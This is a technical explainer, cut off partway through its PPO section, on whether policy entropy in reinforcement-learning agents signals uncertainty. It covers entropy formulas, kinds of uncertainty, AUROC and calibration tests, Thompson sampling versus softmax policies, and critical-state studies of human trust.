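# Policy entropy as an uncertainty signal for reinforcement-learning agents

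## Policy entropy and the kinds of uncertainty an agent can have

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. In a given situation, many agents assign a probability to each available action and then draw one at random according to those probabilities. Policy entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. It is zero when the agent always takes the same action and highest when every action is equally likely.

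People who train reinforcement-learning agents often treat high policy entropy as a sign that the agent is unsure. *No Free Lunch* (2025), a paper on training language models with internal feedback, introduces policy entropy as a measure of the uncertainty in an agent's actions. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026), which concerns language models trained on rewards that a program can check, equates low entropy with higher confidence and high entropy with "greater uncertainty or exploration". But an agent in doubt and an agent that is trying things out can have identical action probabilities. "Uncertain" also has several meanings, which give different results when tested.

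### A robot and its charging dock

For example, a small office robot might have to find its charging dock. The state is the robot's situation at one moment, represented here by its camera image. The actions are forward, back, left and right. After each action, the environment returns a reward of +10 if the robot reaches the dock and −1 otherwise. The policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s and is usually a neural network.

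The return is the sum of the rewards from now on, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. With γ = 0.9, a three-step trip to the dock has a return of −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2, and a five-step trip about 3.1. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which does not require the action probabilities to express how sure the agent is.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a common training method that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* as a simpler alternative to earlier methods that limit how far a policy can move at once. The agent acts for a while with its current policy. PPO then estimates each action's advantage, which is how much better the action should turn out than the policy's average in that state, and raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage. If r is an action's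 new probability divided by its old one and Â is the estimated advantage, PPO maximises the average of min(r·Â, clip(r, 1−ε, 1+ε)·Â). With ε = 0.2, if a good action starts at probability 0.5, raising it above 0.6 in one round does not increase the objective further. Users can add an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for staying random so that the agent keeps exploring.

### The entropy formulas

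For a finite set of actions, the policy entropy in state s is

H(π(·|s)) = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s),

where the sum runs over all actions and the logarithm is natural, which makes the unit the nat. Suppose that at a junction the robot's policy gives left a probability of 0.7 and each of the other three actions 0.1. Left contributes 0.7 × 0.357, or 0.25 nats. Each of the others contributes 0.1 × 2.303, or 0.23. The total is about 0.94 nats.

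The largest possible entropy is log|A|, where |A| is the number of actions, which comes to 1.39 nats for four actions. Dividing the entropy by this maximum gives the normalised entropy, H/log|A|, which lies between 0 and 1. The robot at the junction has a normalised entropy of 0.68. Normalising helps when agents have different numbers of actions, because an entropy of 0.69 nats is the maximum for two actions but only half the maximum for four.

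A normalised entropy of 0.68 may seem high for a robot that turns left seven times in ten, but the three unlikely actions contribute 0.69 of the 0.94 nats. Entropy also doesn't depend on which action has the 0.7 probability, so a policy that gives 0.7 to driving into the wall has the same entropy as one that gives 0.7 to driving home.

Some agents choose real numbers instead, such as a steering angle or the force of a motor. The policy is then usually a Gaussian distribution. In the simulated-robot experiments of Schulman and colleagues, for instance, the network output the mean of a Gaussian, with variable standard deviations. For a standard deviation σ, the entropy of each action dimension is

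½ log(2πeσ²),

and if the dimensions are independent, their entropies add up. At σ = 1 this comes to 1.42 nats. At σ = 0.1 it is −0.88. A negative value is no error, since this "differential" entropy uses probability densities, and a density can exceed 1. But it does mean that zero has no special significance. The value also depends on the units: expressing the same action in millimetres instead of metres adds log 1000, about 6.9 nats. So a threshold that suits one robot may mean nothing on another.

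The formula for a Gaussian policy's entropy does not include the mean action, so a policy centred on "hard left" has the same entropy as one centred on "straight ahead" if their σ is equal. Some implementations learn a single σ for each action dimension and use it in every state. Policy entropy is then constant across states, so it cannot distinguish uncertain states from certain ones for any kind of uncertainty.

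Reports of training runs usually give mean policy entropy, which is calculated for each state and then averaged. This differs from the entropy of the averaged policy, which is calculated after averaging the action probabilities across states. *Examining Policy Entropy of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Personalization Tasks* (Dereventsov, Starnes and Webster, 2022) shows why the difference matters, using handwritten-digit recognition as a reinforcement-learning task with ten actions, one per digit. One agent used Q-learning, which learns a score for each action and then always takes the top-scoring one. Its policy entropy is therefore zero for every image, even before it has learned anything. Yet the entropy of its averaged policy did not dip early in training, because it chose different digits for different images. A second agent, which adjusted its action probabilities directly, did show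 this dip, and it hardly ever chose 2, 7 or 8 for most of its training. The entropy of the averaged policy can thus help detect actions neglected across a whole set of states, but only per-state entropy could indicate doubt in a particular state.

### Five meanings of "the agent is uncertain"

Policy entropy measures how hard it is for someone who knows the policy to predict the agent's next action. This fits what *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) calls "algorithmic uncertainty", which comes from the agent's own computations, such as a random draw from the policy. People who call an agent uncertain almost always mean some other kind of uncertainty, and there are at least five kinds they could mean.

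Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment, and more data cannot remove it. In the same paper's Tetris example, the shape of the next piece is random even for a player who understands the game completely.

Epistemic uncertainty is an agent's lack of knowledge about how the environment behaves or what its actions are worth, which more data could remove. *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (2018) illustrates how this differs from randomness in the outcomes, using a biased coin whose chance of heads has to be learned from flips. After 7 heads in 10 flips, the standard error of that estimate is about 0.14. After 700 heads in 1,000, it is about 0.014, but the next flip is just as unpredictable.

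Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty both describe a prediction. *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies both terms to the reward an agent predicts for an action in a state, and *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (Özalp, 2026) defines epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty about a model's parameters when training data are insufficient. A policy network predicts neither rewards nor its own parameters. Özalp does, however, count the policy's randomness as one source of aleatoric uncertainty in the targets from which an agent learns its value estimates. If a robot picks its turns at random, for example, its return becomes harder to forecast. On this view, policy entropy is a cause of uncertainty about returns rather than a measure of it.

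The agent may not know which action is best. This is narrower than a lack of knowledge in general. A robot might not know whether turning left is worth 3 or 9 but still be sure that left is best, because every other turn is worth 1. Action probabilities resemble this kind of uncertainty more than the other four.

The state may be unfamiliar. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations an agent met in training and those it meets in use, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) state is one unlike those from training. How different a state must be to count as OOD is partly a matter of choice. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened a standard set of test photographs in steps, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% on the originals to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. None of these steps is an obvious point at which to start calling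 the photographs OOD.

Finally, an agent can be uncertain in the sense that its chosen action is likely to be wrong. Guérin and colleagues distinguish this from unfamiliarity by defining a model's scope as the set of inputs on which its output is correct. The scope only partly overlaps with the training distribution, because a model can generalise to unfamiliar inputs and fail on familiar ones. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a paper on aircraft that land by camera, makes the same distinction and treats OOD detection as at best a rough proxy for a model's errors. Both works are about models that label images or locate things in them, where "wrong" has a plain meaning. An agent's action has no label, so calling it wrong requires a reference, such as an expert's choice or a good estimate of the return from each alternative.

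The robot's situation can be certain in some of these senses and uncertain in others. Suppose it has trained for months in a building where the dock is to the left of the junction and the floor is so polished that its wheels slip on one step in five. At the junction, its policy now gives left a probability of 0.97 and the other three actions 0.01 each, for an entropy of 0.17 nats. One night a cleaner moves the dock to the right-hand end of the corridor. The camera image at the junction is unchanged, so the state is familiar and the policy still strongly favours left. But the low entropy doesn't reveal that the floor is as random as before, that the robot's estimate of the value of turning left is out of date (a few more trips would correct it), or that the turn it is about to make is wrong.

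Suppose the cleaner had left the dock alone and a decorator had painted the walls orange. The state would be unfamiliar, but left would still be the correct turn. A monitor that stopped the robot at every unfamiliar image would interrupt this trip unnecessarily.

### What each meaning asks of a test

To test whether policy entropy measures uncertainty, we must first specify which kind of uncertainty we mean, because each kind needs its own labels and test.

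Calibration tests whether probabilities can be taken at face value. Collect all the states in which the policy gives its most probable action a probability of about 0.7. If that action is the best one in about 70% of them, the policy is calibrated at that level. The test applies to the action probabilities and not to the entropy, which is not a probability. It could also be applied to a forecast of the environment's randomness. For example, an agent that predicts a 20% chance of slipping on each step should slip on about 20% of steps. A policy makes no such forecast, so it can't be tested for calibration in this sense. An estimate of epistemic uncertainty must also shrink as relevant data accumulate, as the error did for the coin.

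AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the usual measure of how well a score detects novelty or errors. It equals the probability that the score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| State | Policy entropy (nats) | Unfamiliar? | Action wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | yes | no |
| B | 0.9 | yes | no |
| C | 0.8 | no | yes |
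| D | 0.4 | no | no |
| E | 0.3 | yes | yes |
| F | 0.2 | no | no |

In this example, entropy is a fair detector of unfamiliar states but a harmful detector of wrong actions. Pairing each of the three unfamiliar states with each of the three familiar ones gives nine pairs. A and B have higher entropy than all three familiar states, and E has higher entropy only than F, so entropy ranks 7 of the 9 pairs correctly, an AUROC of 0.78. The same entropy scores do worse than chance at detecting wrong actions, which occur in C and E. Pairing these two states with the other four gives eight pairs. C has higher entropy than D and F, and E has higher entropy than F, but the other five pairs are in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 3/8, or 0.38.

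Varying the entropy threshold traces the curve that gives AUROC its name. In *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*, Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020) tested entropy as a detector of unfamiliar states. For every possible threshold, they plot the share of unfamiliar states that the detector catches against the share of familiar states that it flags by mistake. At a threshold of 0.5 nats, the detector would catch two of the three unfamiliar states above and wrongly flag one of the three familiar ones.

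Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that in image classification, research on errors and research on outliers use this same formula and differ only in the label they put into it. They object that much of the work on OOD detection is presented as a way to catch a classifier's failures but is tested on outliers instead. Guérin and colleagues examined whether this substitution does harm, using 27 OOD datasets and two network designs. They found that very good OOD results could give a false impression of safety, and that ranking monitors by OOD detection did not identify the one that was best at catching errors.

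AUROC and calibration are also independent. Halving every entropy in the table would leave both AUROC values unchanged, because AUROC depends only on the order of the entropies. A score that assigns every state the true average probability of error is calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5.

Comparing AUROC values between agents can be misleading. Jaeger and colleagues show that a method which changes the classifier also changes the set of mistakes to be found, so it can score well by adding mistakes that are easy to spot. Much the same applies when comparing an agent trained with an entropy bonus to one trained without, because the two make different errors. Jaeger and colleagues prefer the area under the risk-coverage curve, where coverage is the share of cases the model still handles by itself and risk is its error rate on that share. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022)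 keeps AUROC as a main measure because risk-coverage curves favor any model that was more accurate to begin with, as an ensemble (several separately trained networks) typically is. The choice depends on whether one wants to judge the whole system or only its warning signal. Both measures are worth looking at when comparing a single policy's entropy with an ensemble.

The six states are a small example of risk and coverage. If the agent handles all six, it errs in 2. If it hands over the three with the highest entropy, it errs in 1 of the remaining 3. The error rate is one third in both cases, even though the agent has handed over half the states.

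The last test, the benefit of intervening, applies when an agent can hand over its work. The novice is the agent that acts by default, and the expert is the more capable human or program that can take over. The benefit is the expected return if the expert steps in, minus the expected return if the novice carries on, minus the penalty for calling the expert. Suppose the robot is about to take the five-step route, with a return of 3.1, and the expert would take the three-step route, with a return of 6.2. The call is worth making if the penalty is 1 but not if it is 4, although the robot's turn is equally wrong in both cases. If the expert would fail too, calling for help gains nothing, however unsure or mistaken the novice is. A score could therefore detect errors very well and still be a poor guide to when to ask for help.

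### Why entropy attracts users anyway

Policy entropy is appealing largely because it takes little extra computation. The policy network has to output action probabilities before the agent can act, so calculating their entropy takes only one more sum. *Uncertainty-Driven Replay Memory for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that common alternatives, including ensembles, need several networks or several passes through one, which takes more computation. Entropy needs no second model and is available for any policy that outputs probabilities, including a finished one whose training data are no longer available. Sedlmeier and colleagues had to fit each of the rival detectors they tested to a collection of familiar states, but could calculate the entropy score directly from the trained policy.

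A comparison of confidence scores for image classifiers is also encouraging. Jaeger and colleagues tested a range of scores across many kinds of distribution shift, and one of the simplest, the probability the classifier gives to its top class, performed best overall. That score is closely related to entropy and takes as little compute. The result may not carry over to policies, because classifiers and policies learn from different signals. A classifier typically trains on correct labels with a loss that is lowest, on average, when its probabilities match how often each label occurs. PPO's objective has no term that encourages this match. It rewards actions that lead to a higher return and, if the designer adds an entropy bonus, more random policies.

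## What a spread-out action distribution can mean: doubt, indifference or deliberate randomness

Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, chooses each action with the probability that it is the best one, given the data so far. The policy's entropy therefore measures uncertainty about which action is best. Most agents trained with methods such as PPO do not work this way. Their policies can also be random because several actions are equally good, or because a predictable agent would get less reward.

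### Thompson sampling

The simplest setting is a bandit problem. The agent repeatedly pulls one of several arms, like those on a row of slot machines, and each arm pays out at an unknown rate. The agent keeps a posterior, a probability distribution over the possible payout rates given the results so far. In each round it draws one set of rates at random from the posterior and pulls the arm with the highest rate in that set.

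Given the data, the drawn rates have the same distribution as the true rates, so the best arm under the drawn rates has the same distribution as the true best arm, A*. If the right-hand arm has a 30% chance of being best given the data, the agent pulls it with probability 0.3. In general, π(a) = P(A* = a | data), so the policy entropy equals H(A*), the entropy of the best arm given the data. A surprising result can raise this entropy, but on average a pull lowers it or leaves it unchanged.

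Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, proved that H(A*) also limits how much the agent can lose while it learns. They measure the loss as regret, the reward from always choosing the best action minus the reward the agent actually earned. Their proof compares what each round costs with what it teaches. The information ratio Γ is the square of a round's expected regret, divided by the expected drop in H(A*) from that round's result. *Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling* (2017) describes it as roughly a cost per bit of information about the best action. If Γ never exceeds some number Γ̄, the expected regret over T rounds is at most

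√(Γ̄ · H(A*) · T),

where H(A*) is the entropy before the first round.

The proof starts from the definition of Γ, by which a round that provides information I has an expected regret of √(Γ·I). The information from all rounds adds up to at most H(A*), the agent's initial uncertainty about the best action. For a fixed total, a sum of square roots is largest when the parts are equal, which here means H(A*)/T per round. Adding up a regret of √(Γ̄·H(A*)/T) over T rounds gives the bound.

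Russo and Van Roy show that Γ is at most half the number of actions when rewards lie between 0 and 1, so Γ̄ is 1 with two arms. An agent that starts with no idea which arm is better has an entropy of 0.69 nats, and its expected regret over 1,000 rounds is at most about 26. If earlier experience has reduced the entropy to 0.1 nats, the limit is 10. Low entropy therefore guarantees low regret for this agent if its prior and its model of the payouts are right.

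### Softmax policies and the amount of data

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning also produces random policies, but it does so by rewarding randomness directly. The agent maximises its expected return plus α times the policy entropy in each state it visits. The coefficient α, called the temperature, sets how much reward the agent will give up for randomness.

For a single decision in which action a has value Q(a), the agent maximises

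Σ π(a) Q(a) − α Σ π(a) log π(a),

subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. At the maximum, Q(a) − α log π(a) is the same for every action, which gives

π(a) ∝ exp(Q(a)/α).

This is a softmax policy, so log(π(a)/π(b)) = (Q(a) − Q(b))/α for any two actions a and b. Its entropy therefore depends only on the gaps between the action values and on the temperature α. In problems with several steps, Q also includes the entropy the agent expects from later steps, but the formula keeps the same form. Data can change the entropy by changing the estimates of Q, but the formula doesn't include how reliable those estimates are.

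A two-armed bandit shows the difference. Suppose the agent initially considers all payout rates equally likely and pulls each arm eight times. The left arm pays out five times and the right arm three times. The posterior for each arm's payout rate is a beta distribution whose first parameter is one plus the payouts and whose second is one plus the misses. This gives Beta(6,4) for the left arm, with a mean of 0.6, and Beta(4,6) for the right arm, with a mean of 0.4.

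With a temperature of α = 0.1, the gap of 0.2 divided by α is 2, so the softmax policy pulls the left arm with probability e²/(e² + 1) = 0.88. Thompson sampling pulls the left arm with a probability equal to the chance that its rate is higher, which is 0.83.

Now suppose the agent has pulled each arm 998 times, with 599 payouts on the left and 399 on the right. The posteriors are Beta(600,400) and Beta(400,600), and their means are still 0.6 and 0.4. The gap between the means is now about nine standard deviations, and the probability that the right arm is better is less than one in a quadrillion.

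| Results so far | Softmax entropy, α = 0.1 (nats) | Thompson entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 8 and 3 of 8 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| 599 of 998 and 399 of 998 | 0.37 | nearly 0 |

Nearly two thousand more pulls leave the softmax entropy unchanged. Raising the temperature from α = 0.05 to α = 1 gives the agent no information about the arms, yet it increases the entropy from 0.09 to 0.69 nats.

### The dispute over "RL as inference"

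The softmax policy is nevertheless often seen as a kind of posterior. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, presents maximum-entropy RL as equivalent to exact probabilistic inference when the environment is deterministic, and to approximate inference when it is not. The framework adds an imaginary yes-or-no variable, "this step was optimal", whose probability grows with the exponential of the reward. The inference problem is then to find which actions are likely, given that every step was optimal. Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, add that one can view maximum-entropy RL as Thompson sampling with the exponentiated return as the posterior.

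*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) objects that this "posterior" is generally not closely related to the probability, given the data, that an action is optimal. Its main example is a bandit with N actions and a single unknown. Action 1 pays 1. Action 2 always pays +2 or always pays −2, and the agent initially gives each possibility a probability of one half. The remaining actions pay slightly less than 1. Trying action 2 once would remove all the agent's uncertainty, but its expected reward is 0, so the softmax policy chooses it less often than any other action.

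The entropy is just as unhelpful, because it hardly changes when the agent learns the only thing it did not know, the reward for action 2. With ten actions and α = 1, the softmax policy tries action 2 about 4% of the time, and its entropy is 2.28 nats out of a possible 2.30. After the agent has tried action 2, the entropy is 2.23 nats if the reward was +2 and 2.22 if it was −2. Under Thompson sampling, the agent chooses between actions 1 and 2 with equal probability and ignores the rest, so the entropy starts at 0.69 nats. It drops to zero once the agent has tried action 2.

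O'Donoghue and colleagues also compared the methods' regret, averaged over the two possibilities. The best strategy, trying action 2 immediately, has an expected regret of 1.5, compared with 2 for Thompson sampling. The regret of soft Q-learning, which estimates Q and acts by the softmax formula, grows in proportion to N even at its best temperature.

The gap also appeared in DeepSea, a grid in which the agent moves down one row per step and finds the only reward by going right every time. The number of episodes soft Q-learning needed grew exponentially with grid size, while Thompson sampling still worked on large grids. The same happened when neural networks replaced the tables of values.

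O'Donoghue and colleagues grant that maximum-entropy RL algorithms can still perform extremely well where exploration is not the bottleneck. They also accept the inference framework as a mathematical device if its "probabilities" are treated as dummy variables and not as claims about which action is best. But someone who uses the entropy of a softmax policy to measure doubt is treating them as such claims.

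They suggest a fix called K-learning, which comes from *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds*, the source of the biased-coin example in the previous section. K-learning keeps the softmax form but adds to each action's estimated reward a bonus that shrinks as the agent takes that action more often, and it changes the temperature on a fixed schedule. In the one-unknown problem, its regret was at most 2.2. K-learning explores efficiently, but its entropy still does not equal the Thompson entropy. In the two-armed example above, the arms have been pulled equally often, so their bonuses cancel, and more data can lower the entropy only through the temperature schedule.

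Two later papers still frame the problem as inference but account for epistemic uncertainty explicitly. *EUBRL* (2025) gives each state and action a "probability of uncertainty". The higher this probability, the more the agent's reward consists of an exploration bonus rather than the estimated reward. In *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right*, Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue (2023) work out what the probability of being optimal should mean when a task has several steps. Their answer complicates the use of entropy even for Thompson sampling.

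Their example is a row of states. In each state, the agent can take a tiny penalty to move right or leave the row without a penalty. The last state gives a reward of +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the agent finds out which only by getting there. The optimal plan is either to leave at once or to go all the way. The softmax policy moves right with a probability of about one half in each state, so in a row of ten states it would reach the end in about one episode in 512. Thompson sampling draws one plan and follows it for the whole episode, so it reaches the end after two episodes on average. The Bayes-optimal agent, which makes the best possible use of its prior and data, goes to the end in the first episode.

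All three agents start with the same ignorance about the last state. In the first state, the softmax policy's entropy is 0.69 nats and the Bayes-optimal policy's is zero. The Thompson agent's entropy is 0.69 nats before it draws a plan and zero in every state afterward. In tasks with several steps, its doubt therefore appears as variation between episodes, which a monitor that computes the current policy's entropy at each step would miss.

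Tarbouriech and colleagues also propose VAPOR-lite, an algorithm that weights each action's term in the policy entropy by an estimate of how uncertain the agent is about that action. The incentive to act at random therefore goes to zero as the uncertainty does. Across 57 Atari games, the agent needed about two thirds as many frames to reach the peak score of an otherwise identical agent with a fixed entropy bonus. But the uncertainty estimates came from an ensemble of reward predictors, so a user of VAPOR-lite already has a more direct measure of doubt than the policy's entropy.

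### Equally good actions and duplicate actions

Eysenbach and Levine note that a maximum-entropy policy has higher entropy in states where many actions lead to similarly good results, and lower entropy where one action is much better than the rest. High entropy can therefore mean indifference. If both arms of a bandit pay out half the time, for example, the softmax entropy approaches its maximum of 0.69 nats as the agent's estimates of the payout rates become more accurate.

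Thompson sampling has a related problem when the arms' true rates are equal. The posterior probability that the left arm is better never converges, however long the agent plays, and the entropy averaged over many runs stays at about 0.5 nats. The agent is in doubt about which estimate will be higher, but resolving that doubt would not increase its reward.

The same thing happens with large sets of similar actions. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Logistic Bandits* (2024) notes that H(A*) can grow without limit as the number of actions increases, and is infinite when actions are continuous. A driver can steer well without knowing whether 10.01 or 10.02 degrees is the better steering angle. The paper therefore replaces H(A*) in its regret bound with the entropy of a rounded version of the unknown parameter, which leaves out distinctions too fine to matter. *An Information-Theoretic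 Analysis for Thompson Sampling with Many Actions* (2018) had already observed that Thompson sampling can keep regret low with infinitely many actions, which the bound based on H(A*) does not capture.

Duplicate actions raise entropy even when only one thing is worth doing. The office robot that turned left with probability 0.97 had a policy entropy of 0.17 nats. Suppose its software has four commands that all turn it left, and the policy divides the 0.97 evenly among them. The robot moves as before, but the entropy is now 1.51 nats. Splitting a probability p evenly over k copies adds p·log k, which is close to log k when p is close to 1. Normalising does not correct for this. The normalised entropy rises from 0.12 to 0.78 because the policy now spreads most of its probability over four of seven commands instead of putting it on one of four.

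Merging duplicate actions before calculating the entropy would solve the problem, but that requires knowing which actions are equivalent, and this can differ from state to state. In a video game, pressing "left" usually moves the character, but it has the same effect as pressing nothing when there is a wall immediately to the character's left.

In a softmax policy, duplicate actions also change what the agent does. If the two-armed bandit above had four identical right-hand arms, each would get as much weight as the original. The chance of pulling one of these worse arms would rise from 0.12 to 0.35, even though the payouts and the evidence were unchanged. The many nearly identical actions in O'Donoghue and colleagues' example take probability away from action 2 in the same way.

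### Randomness as the best strategy

If an agent can see the complete state of its environment and the rules don't change, some deterministic policy is always optimal. This may not be true when the agent faces opponents or hidden information.

If a rock-paper-scissors agent plays rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each, an opponent can exploit it by always playing paper, which wins half the rounds and loses only a quarter. Playing each move with probability one third removes this weakness. This policy has an entropy of log 3, or 1.10 nats, the maximum for three actions. Yet the agent may have no uncertainty about the game, and an expert could not suggest a better policy against a strong opponent.

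Eysenbach and Levine extend this argument to an adversary that chooses the reward function after seeing the policy, and prove that maximum-entropy RL solves a problem of this kind. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021) covers changes to how the environment behaves as well as to the rewards. In both papers the randomness protects against disturbances, so entropy may be high even if the agent has nothing left to learn about its ordinary environment.

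Hidden information can also make randomness useful, especially to an agent without memory. Eysenbach and Levine give the example of a cookie hidden in one of two jars. An agent that always opens the left jar will never find a cookie in the right one. If the cookie is in jar i with probability pᵢ and the agent opens that jar with probability πᵢ on each try, the expected number of tries is Σ pᵢ/πᵢ, which is smallest when πᵢ is proportional to √pᵢ.

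Suppose the cookie is in the left jar with probability 0.8. The best memoryless policy opens the left jar two thirds of the time and needs 1.8 tries on average. Its entropy is 0.64 nats, compared with 0.50 for the cookie's location. Opening each jar with the probability that it holds the cookie takes 2 tries on average. An agent with memory opens the left jar first and then, if necessary, the right one. It needs only 1.2 tries on average, and its policy entropy is zero at every step. Both agents start with the same uncertainty about the cookie, so the difference in their policy entropy comes entirely from memory.

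This example also gives a partial defence of maximum-entropy RL against O'Donoghue and colleagues, although it appeared a few months before their paper. If the reward for opening jar i is ½ log pᵢ and α is 1, the softmax policy is exactly the best memoryless one. Its entropy then does depend on uncertainty about the goal, but because the designer put the probabilities into the reward. Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge that their proof does not specify where such a reward would come from in the general case.

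### Low entropy as a sign that the choice matters

*Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) picks out states with low entropy, whereas someone who reads entropy as doubt would give a human supervisor the states with high entropy. The paper defines a critical state as one in which the choice of action matters a lot. On an empty highway, a self-driving car can speed up a little, slow down a little or drift slightly to one side with much the same result, so a maximum-entropy policy will have high entropy. If the car in front brakes hard, the self-driving car must brake too, and the policy will have low entropy. The paper therefore classifies a state as critical if the policy's entropy there is below a threshold.

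This use of entropy depends on how the agent was trained. Huang and colleagues warn that ordinary training, which maximises return alone, can produce a nearly deterministic policy that makes every state look critical. They therefore used Soft Actor-Critic, a maximum-entropy method that learns a policy and its action values together.

Even then, they found entropy less reliable than the difference between the value of the best action and the average value of all actions. The policy could sometimes gain entropy by exploiting quirks of the environment, such as the clipping of actions. For example, if a simulator treats every steering command beyond the limit as the limit itself, a policy can spread its probability over many of these duplicate actions without affecting the car.

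Huang and colleagues then tested whether seeing critical states helps people decide when to trust an agent. They trained one driving policy for 10,000 iterations and another for 3,000. The policies crashed about equally often, once every 700 and once every 640 steps, but the less trained one failed in some simple traffic situations that the other could handle. Sixty participants saw either each policy's critical states, a one-minute recording of its driving or a random selection of states. Only those who saw the critical states chose to take control significantly more often from the less trained policy than from the other. The result supports showing people critical states, but not using the entropy threshold to find them, because this experiment used action values instead.

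The two uses of entropy can lead to opposite decisions in the same state. Suppose a robot with a softmax policy reaches a junction where both turns lead to the dock by three-step routes, each with a return of 6.2. At another junction, one turn has a return of 6.2 and the other 3.1, but the robot doesn't know which is which, so it estimates both at 4.65. The policy entropy is 0.69 nats at both junctions. Calling an expert who knows the building would gain the robot nothing at the first junction and 1.55 on average at the second. If each call carries a penalty of 1, the robot should call only at the second. It would call at both if it treated high entropy as doubt, and at neither if it treated high entropy as indifference. No entropy threshold can distinguish the two junctions, but an ensemble of value estimates might, because the estimates could differ for the unfamiliar turns and agree for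 the equal ones.

Each reading fails on one of the errors that Huang and colleagues studied. An agent that has not learned to stop at red lights may have high entropy in front of one. Reading this as doubt would correctly prompt a call for help, while reading it as indifference would suggest that the choice did not matter. If the agent has instead learned to do the wrong thing at a red light, its entropy there may be low. Someone looking for doubt would let it drive on, but someone reviewing its critical states would see the mistake.

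Huang and colleagues tested these cases with 72 people in an experiment with the video game Pong. They built sets of supposedly critical states by hand and gave some of them a single flaw. When a set showed the agent taking a wrong action, participants trusted the agent significantly less. When a set left out a state that should have been critical, the drop in trust was not significant. Participants were good at spotting a wrong action but had trouble noticing a missing state, and a state in which the agent wrongly has high entropy would be missing from such a set. They advise users to take control in any state that the user considers critical and the policy does not, which resolves the conflict by relying on the user's judgment of what is at stake.

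### Agents that infer the task as they act

An agent with memory can draw inferences about its task that also affect its action probabilities. In memory-based meta-training, each episode presents a new task from the same family, such as a two-armed bandit with new payout rates. The network's weights stay fixed during the episode, so it can adapt only by storing the results of its actions in memory.

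In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues trained such networks on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandit tasks with 20 steps per episode. They chose tasks simple enough that the Bayes-optimal solution could be calculated for comparison. In the prediction tasks, the networks' probabilities were virtually indistinguishable from the optimal ones. In the bandit tasks, the networks earned nearly the same rewards as the optimal agent, and their action probabilities shifted toward the better arm as results came in. Because the weights were fixed, this shift must come from what the network had inferred about the current bandit.

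Mikulik and colleagues also examined the networks' memory. If an arm either pays out or does not, an optimal agent needs to remember only how many times each arm succeeded and failed, the same counts that determine the Beta posteriors above. The researchers trained small networks to translate between the optimal agent's state and the meta-trained agent's memory, and checked whether the translated states produced the same outputs. The optimal agent could closely reproduce the meta-trained agent's computations, but the reverse did not always hold. The researchers suspect this is because the meta-trained network also stored unnecessary details, such as the order of the results. In the bandit tasks, they could often match the memory of untrained networks about as well, so a match between memory states is weak evidence on its own.

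Even if an agent's inference is perfect, its action entropy need not equal its doubt. The training loss in the prediction tasks directly penalised inaccurate probabilities, but training in the bandit tasks rewarded only the return. The Bayes-optimal bandit agent acts deterministically. It calculates a score for each arm, the Gittins index, which combines the expected payout with the value of learning more, and pulls the arm with the highest score.

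Suppose that such an agent has pulled the left arm once, successfully, and has never tried the right arm. The posteriors are Beta(2,1) and Beta(1,1), so the right arm has a one-in-three chance of being better. Under Thompson sampling, the policy entropy would be 0.64 nats. The optimal agent pulls the left arm with certainty, so its policy entropy is zero, and its doubt is recorded in the counts in its memory.

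## How PPO training sets the entropy of a policy

PPO's entropy bonus directly rewards higher policy entropy. Every update that makes one action more likely than another also changes entropy as a side effect, usually lowering it. The size of the drop depends on the training settings as well as on what the agent has learned.

### The full objective

In each round, PPO takes several gradient steps on the experience the agent has just collected. These steps increase the average, over the visited states, of

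min(r·Â, clip(r, 1−ε, 1+ε)·Â) − c₁(V(s) − V_target)² + c₂H(π(·|s)).

The first term is the clipped objective described earlier, in which r is the action's new probability divided by its old one and Â is its estimated advantage. Clipping takes effect only when r has moved more than ε away from 1 in the direction that increases the objective. With ε = 0.2, once the probability of a bad action has fallen from 0.5 to 0.4, lowering it further does not increase the objective. But if the probability of a good action has fallen from 0.5 to 0.3, raising it again still does.

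Such slips can happen because a neural network uses the same weights in every state, so an update for one state also changes probabilities in others. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) describes clipping as limiting the incentive to change a probability, not the change itself. Clipping still had a large effect when Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated-robot tasks. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The average was 0.82 with ε = 0.2 and −0.39 without clipping.

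The second term trains a value function V(s) to predict the return from state s. PPO uses these predictions to estimate advantages. If V predicts a return of 4.65 at a junction and the robot then takes the five-step route, which returns 3.1, the estimated advantage of that turn is about −1.55. Practical estimators also use V's predictions for later states, which makes the estimates less noisy.

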